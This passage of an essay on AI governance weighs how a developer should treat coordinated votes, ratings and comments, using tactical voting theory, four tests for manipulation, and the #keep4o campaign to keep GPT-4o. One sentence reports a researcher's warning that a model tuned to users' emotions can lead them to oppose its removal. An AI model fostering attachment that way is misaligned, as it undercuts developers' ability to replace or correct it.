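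Tactical voting misleads a developer who wants evidence of what participants prefer, but the case for allowing it is stronger when the participants' votes decide the outcome. *In Praise of Manipulation* (2008), by the political theorists Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees, argues that democrats shouldn't worry about it, and distinguishes sincere from insincere manipulation. A voter who abandons a hopeless favourite to back the better of two leading candidates is sincere, because they want that candidate to win, while one who ranks a weak option above a strong rival without wanting the weak option to win is insincere. Under plurality voting, insincere manipulation never helps the voter, because voting for the option one wants to win always helps that option at least as much.

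Members of parliament routinely vote for compromises that aren't their first choice, and few people call this lying. By the same reasoning, a panel with real authority over a model's rules may vote tactically, provided everyone knows the voting rule. This reasoning doesn't justify inventing facts or people. One objection is that tactical voting gives more influence to people who understand the rule better. The developer can reduce this advantage by explaining the tactics to everybody, or remove it by choosing a strategyproof rule.

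### Four tests and four cases

To help separate advocacy from manipulation, the developer can ask whether the report is sincere by the standard of the participant's role, whether a real person made or approved it, whether the organiser is disclosed, and whether the organiser could defend the plan if everyone read it.

| Case | Sincere? | Real person? | Organiser disclosed? | Survives publicity? |
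|---|---|---|---|---|
| A club urges members to take part | Yes | Yes | Yes, if members can name the club | Yes |
| A club tells members to exaggerate | No | Yes | Perhaps | Doubtful |
| A firm comments in others' names | No | No | Usually not | No |
| Users campaign to keep GPT-4o | Apparently | Apparently | Yes, it was public | Yes |

The publicity test needs care when a group has good reason to hide its organisers, as a support group for gay people may in a country that punishes homosexuality. The developer should then check privately who the organisers are and apply the test to the group's methods.

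A club that urges its members to take part is doing ordinary advocacy, even if it supplies a sample letter. If 500 members answer an open call and few others do, the count will exaggerate support for the club's view. The developer caused that problem by counting open comments, and shouldn't try to solve it by discarding the members' reports.

A club that asks its members to exaggerate is harder to judge. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters belong to the club and would honestly rate an answer 3 out of 10, but follow an instruction to rate it 0. The average falls by 0.3 points. In Dowding and van Hees's terms this is insincere, since the members ask for a result they don't want. The ratings are also false evidence of what the members think of the answer. The club might reply that its opponents exaggerate too, which is a reasonable complaint about the rule for combining ratings. The members are still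 real people with a stake in the outcome, so the developer should keep their reports and change the rule, for example from the average to the median.

Submitting comments in other people's names without their approval is manipulation in any of Coyne's roles, even if some of those people happen to agree with the comments. A firm that drafts a letter for someone who reads it and agrees to send it is only helping them. Ticking a box on an unrelated marketing form isn't approval, so the developer should require consent to the specific text. It should remove comments submitted without this consent and tell the people whose names were used.

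The campaign to keep GPT-4o began after OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that users posting under #keep4o called the newer models cold and robotic. The backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o temporarily for paying users, but the company retired it in February 2026.

Two studies of the posts suggest that most campaigners meant what they wrote. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found that about 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted 57,419 posts by theme. About 30% concerned users' experiences with the model or their trust in OpenAI, 11% collective action, and 10% user rights and AI governance. Sorting posts by theme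 can't show that every account belonged to a different person. But the campaigners organised and made their requests openly, so on this evidence the campaign was advocacy.

OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give the posts from users who missed GPT-4o. The posts were good evidence that some users cared deeply, but not of how many did, because people who didn't miss the model had little reason to post. A survey of a random sample of users could have estimated that number. One researcher also warned that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, so their attachment may be a safety problem. On Coyne's account, the campaigners had no authority over OpenAI because nobody had chosen them to represent other users.

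Many of the requests from users who wanted GPT-4o back didn't require authority over anyone else. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." OpenAI could grant that request without changing other people's assistants, though it would have to keep an old model running. If the same users had marked down good GPT-5 answers to bring GPT-4o back, their ratings could have distorted the model that everyone else used, and the campaign would have failed the sincerity test.
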